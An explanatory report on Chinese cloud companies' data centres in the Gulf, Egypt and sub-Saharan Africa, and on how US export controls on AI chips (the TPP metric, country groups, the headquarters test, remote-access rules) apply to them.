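# Chinese Cloud Companies in the Middle East and Africa, and Export Policy for AI Computing Power

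## How computing power for AI crosses borders

Chinese companies sell cloud computing in much of the Middle East and Africa. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and China's state telecom operators run data centres there or plan to, and Huawei has also begun to offer its own AI chips. US companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the US government restricts where those chips may go and who may have them. Officials and analysts disagree about whether it should tighten or loosen those limits as Chinese suppliers arrive.

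Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It crosses borders in three ways: a supplier can ship chips to a foreign buyer, a provider can build a data centre abroad and sell services from it, or a customer can rent machines in another country and use them over a network. The law treats these routes differently, and the evidence on each is best read separately.

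### Chips, clusters and cloud regions

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. An AI model consists largely of big matrices, and running it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor can do this arithmetic, but an AI chip is faster because it does a great many of the multiplications at once. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. The server version has 528 "Tensor Cores", circuits that multiply matrices and add up the results, according to Nvidia (2022). Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job.

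A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast links so they can work on a single task. Nvidia designed its fastest switching system to join up to 256 H100s, and operators build larger clusters by networking many of these groups.

Training a model takes a cluster of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The developer feeds in a vast quantity of text or other data, and the chips adjust the model's numbers slightly after each batch, constantly exchanging results to keep in step. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change those numbers. The chips only compute an answer to each request. A handful of chips can answer one user, and the total needed grows with the number of users. Fine-tuning falls between the two. It is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a special purpose.

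Whether the number of chips in a news report is enough depends on whether they will be used to fine-tune an existing model or train a new one. In the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) judges that 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That holds for the largest models, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a strong model when it was released in December 2024, on 2,048 weaker Nvidia chips.

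A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a provider sells computing and storage. Much of that business is routine, such as hosting websites, databases and payroll systems. A company can open a region in an African capital without installing any AI chips there, so the number of cloud regions is poor evidence of computing power for AI.

### How regulators measure a chip

Export rules need a yardstick that works for any maker's chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, uses total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the formula:

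TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is included because makers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long, more precise ones, and the bit length corrects for this. In BIS's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently in different modes, the highest score counts.

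For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That headline figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the speed by skipping some of the numbers in a matrix. BIS counts only the speed without it, which is half as high, as a footnote in the Nvidia data sheet confirms. The sum then goes as follows:

- Speed without sparsity: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second
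- MacTOPS: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5
- TPP: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Calculating from the 16-bit figures gives the same result. One H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 that put a chip in the most tightly controlled class under the 2023 rule. Using the headline speed instead gives nearly 31,700, an easy mistake when comparing an American data sheet with a Chinese one.

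TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance. It excludes memory, the links between chips and software, which all affect how much work a chip does in practice. BIS has addressed some of the measure's gaps. Under its 2023 rule, BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that makers cannot avoid the controls simply by selling more, smaller chips. For certain sales to China, BIS now also checks the speed of the chip's memory.

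### The companies

People often call the Chinese providers "state-linked", a label that covers quite different arrangements.

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-owned. The central government controls their parent groups through its commission for state assets. The three companies run China's telephone and data networks, and each has a cloud business.

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes telecom equipment and phones, designs the Ascend chips and runs Huawei Cloud. It says its employees own it through a trade union committee. Critics respond that the employees hold little more than a right to a share of the profits, and that Chinese trade unions are subordinate to the Communist Party. Outsiders have not settled the question. The better-documented link to the state is the money Chinese state banks have lent to foreign buyers of Huawei's equipment.

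Alibaba Cloud belongs to Alibaba, an e-commerce group based in Hangzhou and listed in New York and Hong Kong. Tencent Cloud belongs to Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong, and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company. The state doesn't control either company through ownership, though a fund with ties to China's internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. The two are "state-linked" mainly in the weaker sense that Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work and the Party has committees inside large firms, which also applies to Huawei and the telecom operators.

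Two Gulf companies are important buyers and hosts of chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company, in May 2025. Both companies have close ties to their own governments rather than to China's.

### Licences, lists and country groups

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. American licensing rules still apply after the item has left the United States, covering resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, such as the H100, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes.

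An export that requires a licence can go ahead if BIS approves it. BIS decides applications according to a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of denial for buyers in those countries or with a parent company there. A company in Egypt and a company in China may both need a licence for the same chip but have very different chances of getting one.

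Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar under D:4. When BIS extended its AI chip controls beyond China and Macau in 2023, it reused these groups, so the controls came to cover data centres in Cairo and Riyadh because Egypt and Saudi Arabia were listed for missile technology.

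Most of Africa, including Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco, lies outside Group D, so an ordinary Kenyan company can import an AI chip without the licence that an Egyptian one needs. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, a group of favoured partners, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). But BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips there, exempting only government agencies and companies it has approved.

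Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Under the headquarters test, a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country needs a licence for AI chips wherever it wants to install them, so Alibaba and Tencent need one in Nairobi as well as in Hangzhou. The Entity List goes further and names individual organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019.

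### The three routes, seen from Cairo and Shenzhen

A software company in Cairo that wants to offer hospitals an Arabic-language AI assistant would need chips mostly to run a model, while a start-up in Shenzhen might need them to train a large model of its own. Either company could use any of the three routes.

| Route | Customer | Where the chip stands | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who uses it |
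|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Cairo company | Its own machine room | Cairo company | Cairo company | Cairo company |
| Shipping | Shenzhen start-up | Its own machine room | Shenzhen start-up | Shenzhen start-up | Shenzhen start-up |
| Building | Cairo company | A provider's data centre in Egypt | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cairo company |
| Building | Shenzhen start-up | Its subsidiary's data centre abroad | Subsidiary | Subsidiary | Shenzhen start-up, and anyone who buys from the subsidiary |
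| Renting | Cairo company | A data centre in, say, Germany | Foreign provider | Foreign provider | Cairo company |
| Renting | Shenzhen start-up | A data centre in, say, Indonesia | Foreign provider | Foreign provider | Shenzhen start-up |

If a Cairo company imports servers containing H100s, the seller needs an American licence, because Egypt is in country group D:4. Servers containing Huawei's Ascend chips come from a Chinese seller, but using them may still break US rules. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a warning about certain Ascend chips in May 2025, with penalties up to imprisonment. It is unclear how far BIS could enforce this against an Egyptian firm, but a firm that also buys American technology could lose access to it.

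The start-up in Shenzhen can buy Ascend chips at home, and then no compute crosses a border. American chips need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

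A provider can **build a data centre** in the customer's country, keep the chips and sell their use. A company in Cairo, for example, could open an account with Huawei Cloud or an American rival and pay by the hour to use chips in a data centre in Egypt. The company would not own the chips, and the provider could raise the price or close the account. The provider's nationality does not determine whose chips it uses. A Chinese cloud company might install Huawei's Ascend chips or, if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave it a licence, Nvidia's. It might also have only ordinary servers without AI chips.

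For the Shenzhen start-up, building means setting up a subsidiary abroad and filling a data centre there with chips. The headquarters test counts a subsidiary in Cairo as Chinese, so operating abroad does not avoid the controls on Chinese companies. Under the January 2026 policy, an H200 shipped from the United States to Shenzhen can get a case-by-case review, while the same chip shipped to the start-up's subsidiary in Cairo faces a presumption of denial.

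**Renting** computing power sends only data and results across the border, while the chips stay where they are. The Cairo company might rent machines in Germany. It would avoid needing an import licence and the cost of hardware, but patient records would leave Egypt, which a data localisation law (a legal duty to keep some kinds of data in the country) can forbid.

A start-up in Shenzhen has rented American chips that it could not import. Tan's list of known cases includes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent, which made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s. It also includes Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology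 through clouds in third countries, though they may not have obtained it. The named deals are all in Asia. They show that Chinese firms want American compute and will pay for it abroad, but not how well Huawei's cloud or chips sell in Africa.

Ownership can be more complicated than the table suggests. In a co-location data centre, one company owns the building and supplies power and cooling, while others bring their own servers. If those servers are rented out over a network, the building's owner, the chips' owner and the chips' user may be in three different countries.

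In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as "perfectly legal". Export law dealt with the movement of goods, and a rental moves no goods to the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this in November. Its stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop the use of data centres in third countries to get round existing limits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The new rule still controls hardware. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller now needs a licence for AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in the Gulf that bought its chips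 for local customers cannot freely switch them to serving a large customer from Shenzhen.

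## What Chinese cloud companies have built in the Middle East and Africa

Chinese companies sell cloud services from data centres in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and South Africa. Huawei has also built government data centres in Kenya and Senegal. Huawei runs the servers in Riyadh and rents them out, but in Kenya it was a contractor, and the Kenyan state owns the data centre.

The table lists the main sites and plans as of early December 2026.

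| Country | Provider | What operates or is planned | Sum announced | AI chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei | Riyadh region, open since September 2023 | $400 million over five years | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | Alibaba, in a joint venture led by Saudi Telecom (STC) | Two data centres, opened in 2022 | $238 million to start the venture; separately, up to $500 million pledged by Alibaba | None known |
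| Saudi Arabia | Tencent | At least one zone running in Riyadh; two announced | More than $150 million over several years | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | ByteDance's BytePlus, with the operator Mobily | Riyadh region, announced in September 2026 | $120 million to just over $150 million, depending on the source | Not yet built |
| UAE | Alibaba | Two data centres in Dubai, opened in 2016 and October 2025 | None disclosed | None known |
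| Qatar | Huawei | Government cloud at Doha's Media City, announced in February 2025 | None disclosed | None known |
| Egypt | Huawei | Cairo region, open since May 2024 | $300 million over five years | None known |
| South Africa | Huawei | Johannesburg region, open since 2019 | None disclosed | None known |
| Kenya | Huawei, as builder | State data centre at Konza, in operation | About $173 million, with a Chinese loan | None known |
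| Senegal | Huawei, as builder | State data centre at Diamniadio, opened in June 2021 | About $83 million, with a Chinese loan | None known |

"None known" means no public report gives a type and number of AI chips at the site. The site may still have some, since cloud companies often keep a few in an ordinary region and rent them out by the hour.

The Kenyan and Senegalese figures are the prices of projects that Huawei finished. Most of the other figures are promises to spend money over several years, and they can include staff, training and marketing as well as buildings and servers.

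### Saudi Arabia

Huawei said in February 2023 that it would invest $400 million in a Saudi cloud region over five years, and it opened the Riyadh data centre that September, according to Al-Monitor's *Huawei launches Egypt public cloud service as China ties grow*. The region has three availability zones, according to a company statement carried by Zawya (2025). A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running.

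Alibaba arrived earlier, as a minority partner. According to Verdict, STC owns 55% of Alibaba's Saudi joint venture, an investment fund called eWTPA owns 27%, Alibaba Cloud owns 10%, and two Saudi technology companies own 4% each. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has a stake in STC and has also invested in eWTPA. STC contributed 491.7 million riyals. If that bought 55% of the company, the whole was worth 894 million riyals, or $238 million, which matches the initial investment reported in Xinhua's *Saudi Telecom partners with Chinese tech firm Alibaba on cloud services* (2022). Alibaba's 10% would have cost only about $24 million.

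The venture opened two data centres in June 2022. Qu reported in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, that Alibaba had committed more than a year earlier to invest up to $500 million in Saudi Arabia over five years. The amount it has spent so far is not public. The venture is a Saudi-controlled company that sells Alibaba's technology, though news reports usually call it Alibaba's Saudi cloud.

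It is less clear what Tencent has built. In February 2025 it announced a Saudi region with two zones, due to open that year, and committed more than $150 million over the next few years, according to w.media's *Tencent Cloud enters Middle East, launches Cloud Region in Saudi Arabia* (2025). In January 2026 Dowson Tong, the head of its cloud business, told CNBC that Tencent was "actively exploring building data centers" in the Middle East, but declined to name countries or dates. TechRepublic's *Tencent Expands Cloud Business in Middle East* (2026), which reports on the interview, adds that Tencent already ran one zone in Saudi Arabia.

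Both statements can be true, because a provider can open a zone in rented space in someone else's building. Tencent does operate in Riyadh. In June 2026 it named the city among its recent additions (Tencent Cloud, 2026), and *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (Jambi, 2026) reported further expansion there in November. It is less clear whether Tencent has invested the full $150 million. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the money as already invested, but in the original announcement Tencent promised to invest it over the following years.

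The newest entrant is BytePlus, which sells ByteDance's cloud services to businesses. It announced its Riyadh region in September 2026 at LEAP, a large technology conference in the city. The Saudi communications ministry's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (MCIT, 2026) puts BytePlus's joint investment with Mobily at more than $150 million. *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) gives a lower range. Both figures include Mobily's share.

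### The smaller Gulf states and Egypt

Alibaba entered Dubai in 2016 through a joint venture with Meraas, a local holding company (Reuters, 2016), and opened a second data centre there in October 2025. Customers include Wio Bank, a digital bank in the UAE, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* (2025). Alibaba did not disclose the site's cost, saying only that it was part of a worldwide plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, according to Reuters' *Alibaba's cloud business launches second data centre in Dubai* (2025). Nothing in the announcement suggests that much of this money is going to the Gulf, though articles that mention the $53 billion alongside the Dubai opening can give that impression.

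In Qatar, Huawei plans a "smart campus" at Doha's Media City with a cloud for news footage and government data (Defense One, 2025). Alibaba has agreements to store cloud data in Oman, according to *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf* (El Kadi, 2025), but it has not announced a cloud region there.

Huawei opened its Cairo region in May 2024 as Egypt's first public cloud, meaning one that any paying customer can use, and launched an Arabic language model the same day. A $430 million pledge for North Africa covers the cloud centre and training for thousands of developers. Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* reports a second pledge, of $300 million for Egypt over five years. The two pledges probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

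Huawei wants to build much more in North Africa. At a summit in Egypt in April 2026, it published a reference design for AI data centres in the region, covering power supply, cooling, building structure and cabling, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). The design is sales material, and Huawei did not tie it to a particular site. The company has also bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

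### Africa south of the Sahara

South Africa is the only country in the area with a full Chinese cloud region like the one in Riyadh. Huawei opened it in Johannesburg in 2019. Alibaba chose the cheaper option of signing up BCX, the IT services arm of the phone company Telkom, to sell its cloud to South African businesses.

Elsewhere Huawei has mostly built for governments. It built Kenya's national data centre at Konza, a technology city that the government is building about 60 kilometres from Nairobi, and Senegal's at Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. Macky Sall, then Senegal's president, opened the Diamniadio centre in June 2021 and told the government to move its data there from servers abroad. The project cost 46 billion CFA francs, about $83 million.

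Both are ordinary data centres for government records, websites and payment systems. The two governments planned them to move official data back into their own countries, before generative AI created much demand for AI chips. They are good evidence that Huawei can win and finish public contracts in Africa, but poor evidence that it supplies AI compute there. The Chinese announcements of 2025 and 2026 that mention AI are mostly about the Gulf and Egypt.

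### Whether the sites hold AI chips

Huawei had been trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad for more than a year when Bloomberg reported on its Egyptian bid in August 2026. Bloomberg, as quoted by Alhurra, wrote that a deal could be the first known export of the chips. If so, none of Huawei's regions in the table was known to contain Ascend chips at that point, including Riyadh, which Huawei had promoted as an AI hub since early 2025.

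Customers abroad can now rent Ascend chips instead of importing them. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it at home, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. TechNode's report does not give the chips' location. If they are in China, the service has brought no AI chips to Saudi Arabia and could not be used for data that Saudi law requires to stay in the country.

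### How a Chinese provider wins a contract

A cloud deal often grows out of an older telecoms deal. Huawei has sold network equipment to phone companies across the region for many years, and those companies own data centres, have government customers and know Huawei's engineers. In Egypt, Huawei was to set up its cloud in a data centre belonging to Telecom Egypt, the national operator, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt to Host Huawei's First MENA Cloud Platform*. Tencent does not make network equipment, so it had to reach the same kind of partner another way. It built a cloud platform for the business customers of Mobily, a phone company, in March 2024, according to EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity*. That was almost a year before Tencent announced its own cloud region.

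A local partner can then supply the buildings and power the provider needs, and vouch for it. Mobily is contributing its data centres to the BytePlus project, while BytePlus provides the cloud software and AI tools. For the Chinese company, this is a cheap way to enter a market, as Alibaba's 10% stake in its Saudi venture shows. Partners in the Gulf also bring capital. In *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Semafor, 2026), Karim Alwadi, an academic in Beijing, said that state-backed funds and wealthy families in the Gulf want to invest alongside Chinese technology companies, and that such money is hard to find in China. In return, the Chinese company gives up control, since a partner with 55% of the shares can overrule one with 10%.

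Government work and banking usually require a licence as well. In 2026, Tencent obtained a Saudi "Class C" licence, which MEA Tech Watch's *Tencent Cloud partners with TruKKer to advance AI and cloud operations* describes as the regulator's highest tier for cloud providers. The licence allows Tencent to serve ministries and financial companies, which are valuable customers because data localisation laws stop them from using a data centre in Frankfurt or Singapore. El Kadi argues that such laws created much of the Gulf's demand for cloud regions. Alibaba came to Saudi Arabia after the government said it wanted more capacity inside the country, and American companies have built there for the same reason.

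Some customers come from China too. A Chinese game studio or online shop that already uses Tencent Cloud at home may prefer to keep the same system when it expands to the Gulf. TechRepublic counts this among Tencent's main advantages. These customers give a new cloud region some income from the start, but their business is little evidence of whether Saudi or Emirati companies prefer a Chinese provider.

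Price matters in nearly every account. El Kadi cites analysts who estimate that Chinese digital technology in general is about 30% cheaper than the competition, but warns that estimates vary by type of product. In Alhurra's *Digital Dead Heat in the Desert*, Howard Shatz, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, said that Chinese smart-city equipment, such as cameras and sensors, is cheap, works well enough and comes with few political conditions. Neither claim is about the price of an hour of AI computing, where a cheaper but slower chip can cost more for the same job.

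Huawei also markets its data centres as quick to build. At a sales event, it said that its partly prefabricated designs get a new data centre running in under ten months and that it has delivered more than 1,000 data centres worldwide, according to iAfrica (2026).

Most of the large deals include training. Alibaba Cloud has said it expects its courses to benefit 55,000 people in the Middle East and Africa over three years, including students, customers and business partners. It has partnerships with Khalifa University in the UAE and the Hashemite University in Jordan. Host governments want the skills, and the company gains because engineers who learned on its tools will find it easier to recommend them later.

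Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said Chinese companies struggle abroad with complicated regulation, a shortage of skilled staff and cultural differences (Fan, 2025, *Cloud firms expand overseas footprint*). The article appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate those problems.

### An African data centre on Chinese credit

Saudi Arabia and the UAE can pay for data centres themselves, but many African governments have to borrow, and a Chinese bid can include the financing. El Kadi describes the usual arrangement, which the industry calls EPC+F. The Chinese company does the engineering, procurement and construction, and a Chinese bank provides state-backed finance. The government negotiates one package instead of finding a contractor and a lender separately.

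In April 2019, during a summit in Beijing, Kenya signed a contract with Huawei worth 17.5 billion shillings, then about $173 million, for a data centre at Konza and a set of smart-city systems. The president's office said the finance would be concessional, meaning cheaper than a market loan. China makes such loans through the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China.

The bank's usual terms for a concessional loan are 2% interest and up to 20 years to repay. For as many as seven of those years the borrower pays interest only. In return it must hire a Chinese contractor and buy at least half of the goods from China. Kenya's contract may differ in the details, but the usual terms give a fair idea of what such an offer is worth. For a loan of the full $173 million:

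- Interest in each of the first seven years: 2% × $173 million = $3.5 million
- Repayment in each of the next 13 years: $173 million ÷ 13 = $13.3 million, plus interest on what is left
- Total interest over 20 years: about $48 million

In May 2019 Kenya also borrowed dollars on the bond market, and it paid 7% on the cheaper of its two bonds. At that rate, the same repayment schedule would have cost about $170 million in interest, so the Chinese loan would save Kenya some $120 million over 20 years. If Huawei's price was also 30% below a rival's price of $247 million, that would save another $74 million. Cheap credit can thus be worth more to a government than cheap equipment, and an American cloud company that offers only a better product does not match a Chinese offer that combines equipment with credit.

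A Kenyan state agency now runs the Konza data centre and sells hosting and cloud services to public bodies and companies. Huawei was paid to build the centre, but Kenya carries the commercial risk because it must repay the loan even if the centre attracts too few customers. Huawei carries this risk itself when it runs a cloud region, since it loses money if too few customers sign up.

Senegal also financed its centre with a Chinese loan, and Huawei supplied the equipment and technical help. These two cases show how loan-backed contracts work, but they are too few to establish that loans decide most African contracts. We can learn little from them about the Gulf, where local companies and state funds often provide much of the capital and Chinese companies provide the technology.

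### American companies are still well ahead

Alhurra, an Arabic-language broadcaster funded by the US government, keeps a database of Chinese activity in the region called the China Tracker. It has found "dozens" of agreements involving large Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, many with secret terms (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Lee concludes that China's technology business in the region is broader than it is deep, since much of it consists of surveillance and smart-city projects.

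Lee gives the largest contract with a published value as a $206 million joint venture announced in 2022 by SenseTime, a Hong Kong facial-recognition company, but Alibaba's venture with STC started with $238 million in the same region that year. The Tracker may have left out the Alibaba venture or classed it differently. The difference is small enough that Lee's point about scale still holds.

American deals are much bigger. Amazon plans to spend more than $5.3 billion on its Saudi region, according to MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026). That is more than four times the combined Saudi pledges of Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and BytePlus, which total about $1.2 billion even using the highest figure for each. All of these figures are pledges, and they cover different periods.

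Counts of cloud regions give a similar picture. The Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* compared providers across the Middle East and North Africa in 2024:

| Provider | Home country | Cloud regions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | United States | 5 |
| Microsoft | United States | 4 |
| Amazon | United States | 3 |
| Google | United States | 3 |
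| Alibaba | China | 2 |
| Huawei | China | 2 |

That makes 15 American regions to four Chinese ones, though Tencent has since added one in Riyadh. The Chinese companies do best in Saudi Arabia, where Huawei and Alibaba opened regions while Amazon and Microsoft were still building theirs. Google had launched a region in Dammam in November 2023 and Oracle a second Saudi region in August 2024, but Amazon and Microsoft had scheduled theirs for 2026, as Data Center Dynamics reported. For several years, Saudi ministries that wanted to keep their data in the country could therefore choose Huawei or Alibaba but not Amazon or Microsoft. That advantage is now ending, as Microsoft's region was due in November 2026 and Amazon's in December, according to the ministry.

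Chinese cloud companies never had such a lead in South Africa. Microsoft and Huawei both opened cloud regions there in March 2019, and Amazon, Oracle and Google have since followed.

A region can be one rented hall or a dozen large buildings, so these counts are only a rough guide to market share. El Kadi says American companies dominate the Gulf cloud market, and Semafor says they dominate in Saudi Arabia, but neither gives a percentage. Power capacity would be a better measure of size. Saudi companies publish theirs. Al Moammar Information Systems, for example, is spending $1.2 billion to bring its data centres up to 192 megawatts. The Chinese providers have announced dollar amounts and zones instead, so it is hard to tell how large their sites are.

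### The conflict with Iran

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to regions outside the Middle East. Two zones in the UAE failed at once, which the division into zones is supposed to prevent. Zones protect customers against fires and power cuts, which usually affect one site at a time, but an attacker can choose to hit several.

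This is a difficulty for governments that require data to stay within their borders. A bank can survive the loss of a whole cloud region if it keeps a copy of its data abroad, but a strict localisation law may forbid that.

The attacks do not seem to have made the big companies give up their plans. Before the conflict, Amazon and Microsoft had scheduled their Saudi regions for 2026, and in September the ministry still gave dates within the year. Tencent, BytePlus and Elon Musk's xAI all made their latest Saudi announcements after the strikes. xAI plans to build its first data centre outside the United States in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi communications minister kept to a target of 6.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034 in a speech published by MCIT. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a defence think tank in London, thinks the Gulf states are unlikely to reverse course completely, because their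 reasons for building data centres "remain for now".

Most of this evidence comes from a conference where the host government was seeking investors, so companies were unlikely to announce delays there. Higher insurance costs or a quietly cancelled second phase would take longer to become visible. Attacks on energy facilities in the region were also still in the news in September, and these could shut down a data centre by cutting its power, even if no drone hit it.

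Chinese providers might gain if customers decide Iran is less likely to attack a Chinese company's building than an American one's. That belief is plausible because China is Iran's main oil customer. But the Chinese and American sites are often in the same cities and depend on the same power grids and cables, and no large customer is publicly known to have switched for this reason.

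## How American export rules reach data centres abroad

Whether a data centre in Dubai or Cairo may hold American AI chips depends on the country it is in and the nationality of the company that buys them. Since 19 November 2026, it has also depended on who rents them. BIS added these rules one at a time from 2023 onwards, and for a year and a half exporters had to work around an official rule that nobody enforced.

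### The headquarters test and a rule nobody enforced

The licence requirement for the Gulf and the headquarters test both date from November 2023. The country-based requirement covers countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except a few favoured partners such as Israel. The headquarters test also covers companies based in Macau, which BIS lists separately from the rest of China.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export AI chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have been largely exempt. Most other countries, including the Gulf states and most of Africa, would have had a basic national ceiling of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's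 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

The announcement left an accidental gap. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence. Once BIS stopped enforcing that licence, an exporter could argue that the headquarters test no longer applied either, at least in countries such as Malaysia or Kenya, where exports had not needed a licence before. On that reading, Alibaba could have bought Nvidia chips for a data centre in Nairobi.

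The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, confirming in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 test still applied outside the older licence countries. The agency's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only chips for companies without a head office or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. But BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

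BIS did not disclose how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. The guidance refers companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig sees this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. The firm's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises exporters to find out where a buyer's parent company is based before shipping anything.

### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

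BIS issued its May 2025 guidance on Chinese AI chips on the same day that it gave up the Diffusion Rule. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Its first press release stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export rules. BIS soon reworded this into a warning about the risks of using them, but the legal argument stayed the same. It has three steps:

1. American rules cover a foreign-made chip if its designers used American software or its factory used American machinery. BIS thinks this is probably true of every advanced Chinese AI chip.
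2. Making such a chip for a Chinese company requires a licence, and BIS presumes that Huawei's suppliers had none.
3. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, store or use an item while knowing that somebody broke the export rules in supplying it.

The third step reaches a customer in Africa. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains that the prohibition also binds companies outside the United States. In the firm's example, a data-centre operator breaks the rules if it buys chips knowing that they left the United States without a licence, even if the chips were already abroad by then.

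The guidance set out how BIS interprets an existing offence and did not create a new one. It also made it harder to plead ignorance, since a buyer who has read the warning can scarcely claim not to know about the problem. Its weak point is the presumption in the second step. Huawei could in theory make a chip without American software or machinery, and the prohibition would then not apply. The guidance also predates the Ascend 950, which Huawei now offers to customers abroad, though the same argument would cover that chip if American tools were used to make it.

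### H200-class sales to China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The newer B200 exceeds both limits.

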